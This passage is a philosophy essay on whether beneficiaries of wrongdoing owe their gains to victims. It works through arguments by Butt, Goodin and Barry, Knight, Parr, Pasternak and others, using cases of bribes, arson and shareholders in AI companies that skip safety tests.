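The rule works better for groups than for individuals. Imagine ten people in Martin's position, each with a 30 per cent chance of having got in through a bribe, and suppose three of their fathers did pay one. The ten give up $300,000 between them, which equals the total wrongful gain. But the three who gained from bribes each keep $70,000 they should have given up, and the other seven each lose $30,000 that was rightfully theirs.

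In an endnote, Goodin and Barry say they find it attractive to "err on the side of justice, when in doubt", which counts in favour of giving up the whole $100,000. But it isn't obvious that this is the more just choice. If all ten people did it, they would give up $1 million to get rid of $300,000 in wrongful gains, and the extra $700,000 would come from seven people who had gained nothing from a bribe. Those seven could fairly complain of injustice too. The advice makes more sense for someone who could easily have found out whether their gain was wrongful and chose not to. If Martin could find out by telephoning the retired official, he should do that before multiplying his gain by 30 per cent.

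Shareholders are usually uncertain both whether the company did wrong and how much of their profit came from the wrongdoing. Suppose Tom made his $48,330 on an AI company and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it wronged people. Under the rule, he gives up $14,499 if the whole profit would then be wrongful, or $4,833 if only a third of it would be. He would need some basis for both estimates, but Goodin and Barry don't provide one, and the man in their example already has a number in mind.

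### Gains mixed with honest work

The other reason for paying less is that a wrongful gain may be mixed with the holder's own work. Martin got into Harvard through a bribe, but he presumably passed his own exams and has spent decades doing his job. Goodin and Barry accept that people ordinarily deserve to keep what is due to their own contributions. If Martin's wrongful gain can't be separated from what he earned, he can't give it up without losing something that is rightfully his. They leave open which principle should take priority, but say that at least sometimes he may keep the gain.

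Goodin and Barry don't settle how far Martin's own work protects his gains, though nearly everything he got from Harvard came through that work. If work always protects a gain, he owes almost nothing, and their main example no longer supports their conclusion. If it never does, he loses the rewards of 30 years of effort because of something his father did. A reasonable compromise is to compare his actual income with what he would have earned by working equally hard without the Harvard degree, and to take only the difference, so that he keeps the reward for his effort. But that difference is partly a return on effort too, since the timid Martin earned almost none of it with the same degree.

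Goodin and Barry say that money is easier to give up than most things. Martin, for example, would keep his diploma. They contrast him with someone who bought stolen goods in good faith and has since built plans around them, though they add that losing a large sum can also disrupt a life. If the disruption would harm Martin more than the gain benefited him, he may be able to pay less. They treat such harms as excuses or mitigating factors that leave the basic duty in place. Their theory allows for people usually being excused from the duty, and they don't estimate how often this would happen, so their conclusion is weaker in practice than it first sounds.

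A profit on shares is less mixed in this sense. Tom did very little work for his eight-day gain, and he can hand over part of the cash without damaging the rest. He might answer that he deserves a return for risking his own money. That is a fair point about some of his profit, but it doesn't show that he deserves the part a wrong produced.

### Whether paying has to help the victim

Butt thinks a beneficiary owes nothing more once the victim has been fully compensated, but Goodin and Barry think he must still give up whatever remains of his gain. The two views give the same answer in the original bribe case, the case with ten beneficiaries and ten victims, and the case with a small gain and a large loss. They differ when there are ten beneficiaries and one victim, where Butt would collect $100,000 in total and Goodin and Barry would collect $1 million. If the AI company fully compensated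 the people it had wronged, Tom would owe nothing on Butt's view, but on Goodin and Barry's he would still have to give up his wrongful gain.

Suppose Carl dies without any family the day before Martin finds the cheque. Butt's principle seems to let Martin keep the whole $100,000, which many people would find uncomfortable. It looks arbitrary for one day to make such a difference, and a beneficiary would do better the longer he took to discover the truth. Goodin and Barry's answer is more attractive in this case.

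Their answer is harder to explain, though. If Martin burned the money, he would no longer have a wrongful gain, but nobody would be better off. They wouldn't recommend this, since they suggest useful things to do with a surplus. But if giving up the money matters because of those uses, any rich person's money would serve equally well. So they have to say that Martin in particular has no right to the money, even though he did nothing wrong and no living person has a better claim to it. They say he is "wrongly enriched", but Butt could accept that description without agreeing that Martin must do something about it when no one would gain.

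It is also unclear who could demand the money. A duty owed to the victim to compensate her, like the one in Bazargan-Forward's definition, ends when she has recovered her loss. In the case of ten beneficiaries and one victim, the duty to give up the other $900,000 must therefore be owed to someone else, perhaps the public, or to nobody in particular. Goodin and Barry's remark about the victim's enforceable claim doesn't cover that duty.

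Butt's argument has its own problem when the victim refuses the money. The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen examined what he considers the four best explanations of why innocent beneficiaries should give up their gains. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, he objects that all four imply that victims have a duty not to decline the money, which nobody believes. One of the four is Butt's argument that we undermine our condemnation of a wrong if we keep its benefits. Carl, like Martin, condemns the bribe. If Carl turns down Martin's $100,000, he also leaves the bribe's effects in place, so by Butt's reasoning he should be as inconsistent as Martin would be for keeping the money.

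Butt could reply that Carl is entitled to waive the payment, as a creditor can forgive a debt. That seems right, but Martin's duty to pay would then depend on Carl's claim to the money, whereas Butt had based it on Martin's condemnation of the bribe. Carl's refusal seems to be less of a problem for Goodin and Barry, because Martin could pay the money into a fund without Carl having to do anything.

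### Whether it matters that the wrongdoer meant to benefit you

Martin's father paid the bribe for Martin's sake. In another version, someone with a grudge against Carl bribes the official to keep Carl out, and Martin gets in because he is next on the list. Goodin and Barry think Martin owes the same in both versions. In criminal law, a guilty mind belongs to the person who has it, and they argue that Martin doesn't acquire his father's guilt just because his father wanted to help him. Bazargan-Forward agrees to the extent that his definition bases the duty on the benefit and expressly not on the wrongdoer's intention to confer it.

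Butt disagrees. In his 2007 paper he wrote that intended beneficiaries should feel the duty most strongly, because if they keep the gain, the wrongdoer has achieved the unfair distribution he wanted. In 2014 he changed the hedge case so that Frank's mother swaps the notes to get him a free peacock, then disappears without leaving any assets. Butt finds it very hard to believe that Frank could simply keep the money.

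The mother's role may be affecting our judgment, because people often feel that they should put right what their parents did, whether or not they gained from it. To test the effect of intention alone, we can make the note-swapper a secret admirer whom Frank has never met. Frank still seems to owe Joan £1,000, but it is much less clear that he has a stronger reason to pay than the original Frank, whose gain came from an enemy of Joan's. Goodin and Barry make a similar check by replacing Martin's father with a stranger who wants to keep out his worst enemy's son. They doubt that this changes much, although they concede in a note that being the intended beneficiary might make *some* difference.

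The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Butt says that an intended beneficiary has weightier reasons to pay, though at one point he says only that such a person may see his duty more clearly. He doesn't say that the person owes more than he gained. Jin (2015), in *Intention, benefits, and benefitting from injustice*, observes that most writers rely on intuition to hold that beneficiaries bear some responsibility, and argues that the harder question is how much they bear and in what circumstances. Intention could affect the answer even if it doesn't raise the most a beneficiary can owe. Suppose Joan has lost £1,000, and Frank and another neighbour each gained £1,000 from the same trick, which the trickster played for Frank's benefit. Butt has a reason to ask Frank first. Goodin and Barry would ask each of them for the full £1,000 and then decide what to do with the extra.

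Company directors who cut safety testing to raise the share price mean to benefit the shareholders, including Tom, even if they have never heard of him. Butt wrote about wrongs committed for a family or a nation, not a company. But he counts later members of a nation as intended beneficiaries when their predecessors acted to enrich it, so shareholders would plausibly count too. If so, Tom would have a stronger reason to pay than Omar, whom the arsonist never meant to help. Goodin and Barry would ask Tom to give up only his wrongful gain, whatever the directors intended.

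## Whether benefiting creates a duty of its own

The baker two streets from Ruth had as good a year as Omar. If the beneficiary principle is right, the baker still owes her less than Omar does, because none of his money came from the fire. Knight doubts that anyone can justify this difference. He points out that defenders of the principle nearly always use examples in which one innocent person has good luck and another has bad luck. We can't tell from those examples whether the wrong matters or only the luck does.

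### Lucky bakers and unlucky restaurateurs

On Knight's luck egalitarian view, Omar should help Ruth, but only because he was lucky and she was unlucky. Knight compares this explanation with the beneficiary principle by adding another person to the story.

In what Knight calls the Bystander Case, the extra person is exactly as well off as the beneficiary, but through other unchosen luck, such as natural talent. For example, the baker might have been born with an unusually fine palate, which earned him an extra $30,000 last year, the same amount Omar gained from the fire. If only Omar has to pay Ruth, he ends up poorer than the baker because of a crime that happened while he was asleep. Knight sees no justification for this inequality.

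In the Unfortunate Case, the extra person is as badly off as the victim, but nobody wronged her. Suppose lightning destroyed Ines's restaurant on the night of the arson. Under the beneficiary principle, Omar has a special duty to Ruth and none to Ines. In Knight's numerical example, the victim and the unlucky person each have $10,000 a year, and the beneficiary receives another $10,000 a year from the wrong. Under the principle, all of that extra money would go to the victim, who would then have $20,000 while the unlucky person still had $10,000. Knight would split it equally between them, so that each had $15,000.

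Defenders of the principle can answer that they never meant it to be the whole of morality, and that we should help people in severe need before we settle anyone's debts. Knight replies that the duty to help the poor then mostly determines what we should do. That reply is fair when someone has only $10,000 a year, but it doesn't help us much with Ruth, who may have savings and a comfortable life even after losing $100,000.

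Knight also looks for a deeper reason to treat Omar and the baker differently. The philosopher Todd Calder appeals to the legal principle of unjust enrichment, and says that if a child gives a friend his toy because he mistakenly thinks it is the friend's, the friend should return it. Knight imagines a second friend whose toy fell out of the sky, and asks why the two friends shouldn't share the loss. Calder would say that the first friend isn't entitled to his toy, but Knight thinks this repeats the law's answer without defending it. A libertarian might say that someone violated Ruth's rights and that we should remedy the violation. But Omar's customers paid him freely, so by libertarian standards the money is his.

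Barry and Wiens reply that Knight's own view applies too widely. In their example, Bill takes shelter in a café during a terrorist bombing and meets Susan there. They go on to build a very profitable business. They were lucky and the people injured in the bombing were unlucky, so Knight's view applies to them just as it applies to Omar. Yet it seems far-fetched that they owe the injured anything special. Barry and Wiens add that Knight can't explain why a beneficiary owes the victim in particular. This second objection wouldn't trouble Knight much, because he denies that there is any such duty.

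Share profits raise another difficulty for Knight. Luck egalitarians generally let people keep what they win from deliberate gambles, and Tom deliberately bet on a share price. If his whole profit counts as winnings, he may owe nothing on Knight's view. Knight does say that nobody can acquire an entitlement to stolen goods by courting a thief for presents, since the thief had no entitlement to pass on. It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers profits that a company made by endangering people.

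### Why the same wrong should connect them

Someone who thinks beneficiaries should give up their gains can still ask why the money should go to one victim rather than another. Duus-Otterström (2017) calls this the common-source problem in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*. In his main example, Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare, who knows nothing about the theft, and disappears. Someone unconnected with Ada has stolen $100 from David. Clare, Bob and David are all reasonably well off. If Clare gives up the $100, should it go to Bob rather than David?

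Robert Huseby, who rejects the beneficiary principle outright in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, thinks there is little reason to favour Bob over David. According to Duus-Otterström, Huseby's view is that Clare might as well toss a coin or give each man $50, since both are innocent and lost the same amount. Huseby calls the causal link between Clare's gain and Bob's loss "a quite superficial reason" for preferring Bob. The claim that wrongs are worse than accidents doesn't favour Bob either, because David was also wronged.

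Duus-Otterström looks for an answer in corrective justice. One answer depends on what Ada wanted. Suppose she robbed Bob because she disliked him, and gave the $100 to Clare because Bob can't stand Clare. If Clare gives the money to David, Ada has still succeeded in making Bob poorer, so Clare has to pay Bob to defeat the whole plan. But if Ada only wanted a present for Clare, and would have robbed anybody to get it, Clare can defeat her plan by giving the money to anyone.

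His other answer, which he calls weak restitution, is to return a benefit to whoever would have had it without the wrongdoing, even if that person never owned it. He illustrates this with a case from Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland, in which Polly bribes a hiring committee to reject Adam, the best candidate. Sam gets the job instead, and would otherwise have taken one that paid 20 per cent less. Adam never owned Sam's salary, but the extra pay would have gone to him.

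This seems to fit Omar well, because his new customers would have eaten at Ruth's. Haydar and Øverland would probably resist applying it to him. They think a country that earns more from its oil after an invader destroys a neighbour's oil facilities owes the neighbour nothing special, since the two were only competing loosely in the same market. Duus-Otterström thinks it does owe something, because the revenue would have gone to the neighbour. He accepts that the principle can't cover every distant consequence of a wrong, but doesn't say exactly where it stops.

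He asks mainly where a gain should go once someone is giving it up, which leaves open whether Omar must give it up at all. He does think weak restitution is some reason for Sam to pay Adam before anyone else does, because Sam has the extra income. But Omar could reply that Ruth had no right to those customers. If the council had moved a bus stop and sent them to him, she couldn't have asked him for the money. So if Omar owes her anything, it must be because of the arson, and that returns us to Knight's question of why an innocent person should have to pay because of someone else's crime.

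Duus-Otterström doesn't discuss shareholders, and his answers would apply to only some of them. Suppose an AI company trains its system on a photographer's pictures and wrongly refuses to pay her fee. The unpaid fee is now part of the company's profits, so weak restitution favours giving it to her. Now suppose the company skips safety tests, and its system destroys the records of a small clinic, costing the owner, Nadia, $200,000. The shareholders gained what the company saved on tests, which would otherwise have gone to the testers. The directors also had no wish to harm Nadia. In this case, neither of Duus-Otterström's answers explains why a shareholder who gives up the gain should send it to her and not to some other victim.

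### A tainted gain without a debt to the victim

A shareholder could still have a reason to give up the money. Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, argues that some gains from wrongdoing are tainted, but that people who give them up don't specially owe them to its victims.

Parr begins with an embezzler who takes equal sums from two people, gives half the total to an innocent recipient and spends the rest on wine. At first, the recipient doesn't know whose money she has, so she ought to treat the two victims alike. Then she learns that all of it came from the first victim. Parr thinks it would be unfair to give that victim priority, because the second victim did nothing to deserve having her money spent on wine.

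Most people will probably say that the money belongs to the first victim. Parr accepts this kind of answer in a case where a thief gives away a stolen Picasso and destroys a Miró that he stole from someone else. The recipient should return the Picasso to its owner. But she would have to return it even if the wind had carried it to her house, so her duty does not depend on benefiting from a wrong.

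Another reply is that the recipient can repay the first victim while everyone together compensates the second. Parr answers that both victims then end up with the same amount, so the beneficiary principle makes no difference to them. This seems too quick, because the principle is largely about who should bear the cost. Omar cares a great deal whether he pays Ruth $30,000 himself or shares the bill with the whole town.

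Parr himself thinks a gain is tainted when the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it. A recipient who keeps such a gain lets an immoral plan succeed, which he thinks is bad in itself. He supports this by comparing two cases in which we could cheaply and painlessly move an eye from someone with two eyes to someone born with none. In the first, the donor was born with both eyes. In the second, she was born with one, and her parents stole the other from a stranger who can't be traced. Parr thinks we have more reason to move an eye in the second case, though the blind person's need is the same in both.

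On this view, the recipient should give priority to victims of injustice in general and to people who have suffered the greatest harm. She needn't give anything up if that would waste it. Omar's gain isn't tainted, since the arsonist never meant him to have it, and Parr would treat it like any other luck. Tom's gain probably is tainted if the directors skipped the tests to enrich shareholders. But he could give it to people harmed by some other company, and Nadia would have no special complaint.

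Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, objects to the comparison with the stolen eye. He argues that the parents' wish to give their child a second eye was the good part of their plan. The immoral part was stealing it, and moving the eye to someone else doesn't undo the theft. He also imagines a mother who steals an eye for no particular reason and later gives it to her one-eyed child. Parr seems committed to saying that we have less reason to move this eye than one that the parents stole for the child, which Lindstad finds hard to believe.

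His first point applies to companies too. Directors ordinarily do nothing wrong by wanting shareholders to make money. If they endanger people for that purpose, our objection is to the danger, and a shareholder who gives away the profit does not obviously correct anything.

### Four experiments with $10,000

Knight, Parr and their opponents all rely on judgements about cases, so it matters whether other people share those judgements. Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry ran four experiments on this in a 2017 study, which Lindstad cites as evidence that people commonly believe beneficiaries have special duties. The participants were users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first experiment seems to have had only about 50 participants, since three of them made up 6 per cent.

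All participants read about Walter, who received $10,000 because of an injustice. He had no part in it, and nobody could find the people responsible. John was the victim of this injustice, while Hugh had suffered very bad luck. John and Hugh were equally disadvantaged, and each earned just enough to meet his basic needs. Walter didn't need the money and believed he should give some of it away. Participants used sliders to say how much Walter should keep and how much each of the others should get.

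In the second experiment, Hugh was the victim of a different injustice. The third included a victim of another injustice and an unlucky man called Bill. It also added an uninvolved person, Charles, who had fully compensated all three. The fourth made the compensation more explicit by adding that the three no longer minded what had happened to them.

| Experiment | Average to John | Average to a victim of another wrong | Average to the unlucky man | Participants who favoured John |
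|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. John and an unlucky man | $4,591 | – | $2,384 | 64% |
| 2. John and another victim | $4,902 | $2,299 | – | 71% |
| 3. All three compensated | $3,155 | $1,533 | $1,486 | 50% |
| 4. Compensation made explicit | $3,038 | $1,643 | $1,174 | 32% |

The first result is awkward for Knight because the researchers modelled the case closely on his. Only 28 per cent thought Walter should give money away without favouring John. The second result is equally awkward for Huseby and Parr, who see no reason to prefer one victim to another. But Hugh still received more than $2,000 on average in both experiments, so participants didn't think Walter's connection with John was all that mattered.

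The last two experiments are harder to interpret. John received the highest average amount even after Charles had compensated him, which suggests that some participants thought Walter still owed him something. But 48 per cent didn't favour John in the third experiment, and 51 per cent didn't in the fourth. Neither figure was significantly different, statistically, from the share who did favour him. The participants disagreed about whether a beneficiary's special duty ends when the victim has recovered his loss, as Butt says it does.

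These experiments are also less informative about the baker than about Ines. None of them included an equally lucky person whose money had nothing to do with a wrong, so they don't test Knight's Bystander Case. Participants also read that Walter already wants to give money away, so their answers show where they think it should go but are weak evidence that he has a duty to pay.

Some participants may also have assumed that the $10,000 was originally John's. Lindauer and Barry think this is unlikely to explain the results, because only three people in the first experiment gave him all of it. That is reasonable, though someone who suspected the money was John's might still have wanted to leave some for Hugh. Lindauer and Barry acknowledge that popular agreement doesn't provide a principled reason for the duty. But it does mean Knight can't safely assume that most people will find his even split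 more natural.

### When keeping a gain sustains the harm

Barry and Wiens offer such a reason, but to do so they give up the idea that benefiting creates a duty by itself. They propose that an innocent beneficiary owes the victim a remedy if and only if receiving and keeping the gain sustains the wrongful harm. Most people already accept strong duties not to contribute to wrongful harm, and Barry and Wiens think that someone who sustains a harm contributes to it, even if he had no part in starting it.

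A beneficiary can do this by holding an object or money to which the victim has an unresolved claim. The claim can extend to property other than the stolen object. Suppose a thief with $10,000 of property steals John's $8,000 car, then gives his own old car to Susan. John has a claim to $8,000 of the thief's $18,000 in property, which includes the old car. If John can't recover his loss from the thief, he can claim against Susan, up to the value of the car she received.

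The other way involves a claim on a social practice or institution. Barry and Wiens imagine a law firm that systematically disadvantages women in promotions. No particular woman may be able to show that a particular job would have been hers, so restitution doesn't apply. But the women have a claim that the firm should treat them fairly. A promoted man sustains the harm if three conditions hold:

- The practice directly gave him an advantage.
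- He got his promotion through that advantage.
- The advantage went against the women's claims on the firm.

His duty lasts until the firm compensates the women, he compensates them himself, or he works to change the practice. A man who had the same unfair advantage but didn't get promoted has no special duty, because he gained nothing material from it.

The criterion also has to explain why some beneficiaries owe nothing. If a thief steals John's car and John buys a replacement from Susan, she makes a sale because of the theft. Barry and Wiens see no reason she should share the proceeds with him. He had no claim to her car or to the money he freely paid for it. The couple who met in the café are in the same position toward the people injured by the bomb.

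Omar's case looks a lot like Susan's, since he sold dinners to people who needed somewhere else to eat. But Barry and Wiens also discuss Brent, who gets a job because a thief stole the car of the only other candidate, Wanda, and she missed her interview. They think Brent owes Wanda something because she had a claim to take part in a fair hiring process without being obstructed. Ruth could say she had a similar claim to compete for customers without anyone burning down her restaurant. Whether someone owes anything under the criterion therefore depends heavily on which claims we think people have. Barry and Wiens acknowledge this when they discuss a company that gains market share after a rival's hostile takeover of a third company. They say we can't settle what the company that gained owes until we agree on who had a claim to what.

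### A shareholder who changes nothing

Suppose Tom owned shares in the company that skipped the tests, didn't know it had skipped them, and sold the shares at a profit. Of that profit, $10,000 came from the money the company saved. The company later goes bankrupt without paying Nadia anything. She is $200,000 short whether Tom keeps the $10,000 or loses it at a casino. His keeping it makes a difference to her only if the alternative is paying her.

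Barry and Wiens don't discuss shareholders like Tom, but their criterion gives him a good defence against the claim that he holds something of Nadia's. The company destroyed her records and took no money from her. Tom's profit came from whoever bought his shares, so she can't trace it to anything she lost. A dividend might be different, because if the company had paid its shareholders cash it needed to compensate Nadia, they would have received money that should have gone to her.

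She has a stronger case if she can appeal to a claim on an institution. She might say that the rules governing AI companies ought to protect people from untested systems, and that shareholders profited because those rules were too weak. Barry and Wiens argue similarly that people who innocently buy cheap clothes from sweatshops benefit in violation of the workers' claims to decent labour rules, and therefore owe the workers something. By the same reasoning, Tom would sustain the harm to Nadia as long as he kept his profit and neither compensated her nor worked for better rules.

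Lindstad thinks this argument confuses two senses of sustaining a harm. In the narrow sense, someone sustains a harm if he is in a position to end the violation of the victim's claim, as someone holding a stolen bicycle can do by returning it. In the broad sense, anyone who could reduce the victim's loss and doesn't, including every rich stranger, is sustaining the harm.

Brent's case shows why the difference matters. If he can resign and persuade the firm to interview Wanda, he can give her the fair chance she had a claim to. But if the firm has stopped hiring, his resignation would do nothing for her. He could give her money, but that would only make up for some of her loss, not give her a fair chance, and other people could compensate her just as well.

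Tom's position is even weaker than Brent's. He can't go back and test the system, and he has already sold his shares. He could write to a politician about AI regulation, but so could the baker. If he paid Nadia $10,000, he would reduce her loss by no more than the baker would by paying the same amount. He therefore doesn't sustain the harm in the narrow sense, and in the broad sense he sustains it along with everyone else who could afford to help. Barry and Wiens could answer that Tom is different because he gained through the violation of her claim. That is true, but it relies on the idea that gaining matters in itself, which they had hoped to avoid.

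### Whether any other rationale is left

Lindstad makes much the same objection to Butt's argument from condemnation, since the baker can condemn the arson too. To single out Omar, Butt must add that we should make the world more like the one in which the wrong never happened. Lindstad replies that giving up a gain doesn't change the past. He adds that a woman conceived through rape can condemn the rape without wishing that she didn't exist. Butt limited his argument to gains that people can give up, so the example may not refute him, but it does suggest that we can condemn a wrong without regretting everything that followed from it.

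Lindstad doesn't conclude that the beneficiary principle is false. In his own example, a driver deliberately runs over the leading candidate for a job so that his friend Peter, the second-best candidate, will get it. The driver later confesses to Peter and dies without leaving anything of value. Lindstad is inclined to think that Peter has a special reason to help the victim, but he objects that Butt, Parr, and Barry and Wiens haven't explained why.

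Another option is to derive the duty from a more general principle such as fair play, which says that people who benefit from a shared scheme should bear their share of its burdens. This principle fits a passenger who rides a tram without paying, because the tram would stop running if enough people did the same. But Omar didn't join any scheme with Ruth or the arsonist, and his keeping the money doesn't threaten one. Even if fair play could cover him, his duty would come from that principle, so benefiting from a wrong wouldn't create a duty of its own.

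Some writers on climate change give the beneficiary principle a smaller role, alongside the principles that polluters should pay and that people who can afford to help should pay. Heyward (2021) argues that the beneficiary principle is redundant if it only supplements or limits these two, and that it could have a role only as an independent principle with the same standing. If she is right, its defenders can't avoid Lindstad's challenge by giving it a smaller role.

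Bazargan-Forward responds to that challenge by arguing that benefiting as such grounds a duty. He starts from the intuition that the proceeds of a wrong are tainted, and that a beneficiary becomes implicated in the wrong if he doesn't use them to remedy it. Parr also talks about taint, but for Bazargan-Forward the money has to go to the victim whose loss produced the gain. In his handout, he connects this with what he calls the Service Principle of Compensation, which begins with the wrongdoer's responsibility for the damage. A sceptic will ask how that responsibility affects an innocent person who merely received something. This is easier to see in Peter's case, where the driver acted for his sake, than in Omar's.

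After Bazargan-Forward's talk, the philosopher Abe Roth asked why the duty had to be directed. Bazargan-Forward replied that he meant only that the beneficiary must pay *that* victim and not someone else's. This doesn't fully answer Roth, because the person who should receive a payment isn't always the person it is owed to. If I promise you that I will pay for your niece's piano lessons and then don't, I break my promise to you, even though the money should have gone to her teacher. Tom could likewise have a duty to send Nadia $10,000 without wronging *her* by failing to send it.

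The more recent *On corrective and distributive requirements* also questions what it means for beneficiaries to owe victims something. If the principle belongs to distributive justice, it corrects an unfairness between the beneficiary and the victim. A retired teacher who made $10,000 from her only shares might then owe nothing to the owner of a wealthy clinic, even if every dollar came from the skipped tests.

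## Investors who choose or intend to benefit

Frank was on holiday when the topiarist cut his hedge, and Martin was a teenager when his father paid the bribe. Philosophers chose such examples because it is hardest to justify charging someone for a gain he did nothing to get. Butt states his principle for people who receive benefits involuntarily, but most investors act to get theirs. Tom, for example, opened an account and picked a company when he could have bought a government bond.

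If taking a wrongful gain is itself a wrong, then Tom did wrong, and sceptics can no longer object that he was merely lucky and shouldn't pay for someone else's conduct. He might also owe more than the $10,000 he gained from the skipped tests. Butt, Goodin and Barry hold that an innocent beneficiary owes at most his gain, which would still leave Nadia $190,000 short.

### Pasternak's argument for paying more than the gain

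Avia Pasternak, a political philosopher, argued in "Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing" (2014) that voluntary beneficiaries can owe more than they gained. She accepts the beneficiary principle but adds that people have a duty to victims "not to benefit from the wrong done to them" (quoted in Unterreiner, *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*). In her view, someone who could have refused the gain but took it has broken that duty, so he owes a penalty as well as compensation.

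In Pasternak's example, a company signs a contract with an overseas factory, knowing that the bosses violate their workers' rights. The deal raises the company's profits by lowering its costs. Suppose the workers should receive $3 million, the factory can pay only $1 million, and the company made $500,000 from the deal. An innocent company would owe at most the $500,000. Pasternak thinks it is reasonable to make this company pay more.

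The extra charge applies only because the company knew about the abuse and could have turned the contract down, and because the workers need compensation that the factory can't fully provide. Pasternak treats people who benefit unwittingly or under duress as innocent beneficiaries who need only give up what they gained.

It is harder to say how much extra the company should pay. If the extra is a penalty, it should reflect how badly the company behaved, which may be the same whether the workers lost $600,000 or $3 million. If it is a contribution to the workers' losses, it should reflect what they still lack, and the company might have to pay the remaining $2 million. That would treat the company much like the factory's owners, even though it did not abuse anyone.

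A more basic problem with the example is that the company's orders help to keep the factory running, so it contributes to the abuse as well as benefiting from it. Pasternak says that the company is liable because it accepts the benefit, but we can't test this while it is also paying the bosses. Suppose instead that the factory has closed and the bosses have fled. A bank is selling the leftover shirts at half price, and a shopkeeper who knows how the workers were treated buys 500 of them. He can't encourage the bosses or prolong the abuse. Some people will still feel that he is profiting from the workers' misery, but it is much less clear that he wrongs them than that the company did by signing the contract. Tom's purchase resembles the shopkeeper's more than the company's, because his money went to another investor.

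A duty to refuse wrongful gains can also leave victims worse off. If conscientious people avoid a company's shares, less conscientious people will own them and keep the profits. Nadia would presumably prefer the shares to belong to someone who would pay her. Pasternak could answer that a person who takes a gain to pass it on to the victims isn't really benefiting. That seems right, but then the duty concerns what people do with the money at least as much as whether they accept it.

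### Intending to gain from a wrong you can't prevent

Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, argue that philosophers on both sides of the debate have wrongly presumed that people who can't avoid benefiting from a wrong are innocent. In their view, some of these beneficiaries intend "in certain ways" to benefit, and they do wrong by forming that intention and acting on it. It is difficult to say which ways of intending to benefit are wrong.

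Suppose Omar owns a restaurant in a town where a gang burns down another restaurant every few months. He has told the police everything he knows, and after each fire he gets more customers whatever he does. He might hope for a good year, knowing that some of his income will come from the fires. He might plan for them by hiring two extra cooks. Or he might want another fire, and be disappointed when the police start guarding the street.

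Wanting another fire is the ugliest of these attitudes, but it isn't an intention. I can want it to rain tomorrow, but I can't intend it, because I don't control the weather. Omar can't intend a fire either, because he doesn't control the gang, though he can intend to profit from one. He does act on an intention when he hires the cooks, but this seems fairly harmless, since a hospital that adds beds to its burns unit is also preparing for the gang's fires.

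The philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Goodin and Pasternak cite, offers one way to distinguish Omar from the hospital. Bratman treats an intention as a commitment that shapes what a person does next. Someone who intends to reach a goal looks for ways to reach it and rules out options that would get in the way. Once Omar has hired the cooks, he needs the fires to pay their wages. Suppose he then learns where the gang meets. The hospital's managers would call the police, but Omar keeps quiet because he can't afford for the fires to stop. His plan has given him a reason to protect the wrong, and he has acted on it.

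Jin complains that earlier theories neglected the psychology of beneficiaries, and investors in the same company can have different states of mind. Suppose an AI company delays a new model by three months to finish its safety tests, and the share price falls by 10 per cent. An investor who only hoped for a profit will be disappointed. Another bought the shares because he expected the company to skip the tests and beat its rivals, so he now has no reason to keep them. A third writes to the directors and demands that they release the model at once. He is trying to bring about the wrong, and if the directors do as he demands, he has contributed to it.

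The second investor is the hardest to judge. He did nothing to make the company skip its tests, but he bought shares expecting it to endanger people and expecting to profit as a result. If Goodin and Pasternak are right that a person can do wrong by acting on an intention to benefit, he is a plausible example. He could have forecast the danger without buying the shares, which is a reply to critics who might say that he merely made a cynical forecast.

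### A pension saver, a venture investor and a late buyer

Gwen is a nurse whose employer enrolled her in a pension scheme. Her $80,000 pension is in an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to their size. She has never looked at the list. If 2 per cent of her pension, or $1,600, is in an AI company whose shares rise by 47 per cent, as Anthropic's had by early December, she gains $752 without knowing it.

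Gwen could have opted out of the scheme, so in a thin sense she chose to benefit. But she benefits unwittingly, and Pasternak would count her as innocent. She doesn't intend to profit from any wrong the company commits, and the fund's managers probably don't either, since they buy the shares because the company is on the list. At most Gwen owes whatever part of the $752 came from a wrong.

Her position changes if she learns what the company did. If her scheme offers another fund at a similar cost and she stays in her current one, she becomes a voluntary beneficiary of later gains, though not of the gains she has already made. If she can leave only by giving up her employer's contributions, she hardly has a free choice. Taking a penalty from her in addition to her gain would then be very harsh.

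Stefan is a venture investor, someone who buys part of a young company hoping it will grow. He put $5 million into an AI company in its first year, after long talks with the founders. He invested freely and meant to profit. Six years later, the company skipped its safety tests. When Pasternak's company signed its contract, it knew that the factory was abusing its workers, whereas Stefan could only have known when he invested that something might go wrong.

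The investor's choices after he learns that the company skips tests matter more. If he can sell his shares but keeps them for further profit, he knowingly chooses the later gains. If the company restricts sales, he may be unable to avoid those gains, and Pasternak's argument gives little reason to assign him extra responsibility for them. Goodin and Pasternak's argument could still apply if he makes plans that depend on the company continuing to skip tests. It could apply from the beginning if he backed the founders because they promised to release models before anyone could test them properly.

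Tom bought his Anthropic shares after several public warnings. AI employees had issued the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first. The letter, the essay and the IPO filing's warning about insurance all came out before the shares began trading, so everyone who has bought shares on the exchange could have read all three first.

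Tom therefore can't claim that nobody told him AI was dangerous. But Pasternak's company knew that the factory was violating people's rights, whereas a warning about danger doesn't show that a company is wronging anyone. A chief executive who asks for outside evaluators may be taking more care than his rivals, but this one was also asking the industry to control its pace while his own company kept competing. Readers could reasonably suspect that the industry was taking risks it shouldn't, without knowing whether Anthropic was to blame.

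That suspicion matters even if it falls short of knowledge. Goodin and Barry wouldn't let Martin leave his father's letters unread, and it would be odd to excuse Tom because he preferred not to look. He is more responsible than Gwen, who didn't know which companies she owned. But a penalty like the one for the knowing company would require that evidence of a particular wrong was already available to him, such as an investigators' report that the company was skipping its tests.

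### People who profit from a wrong they oppose

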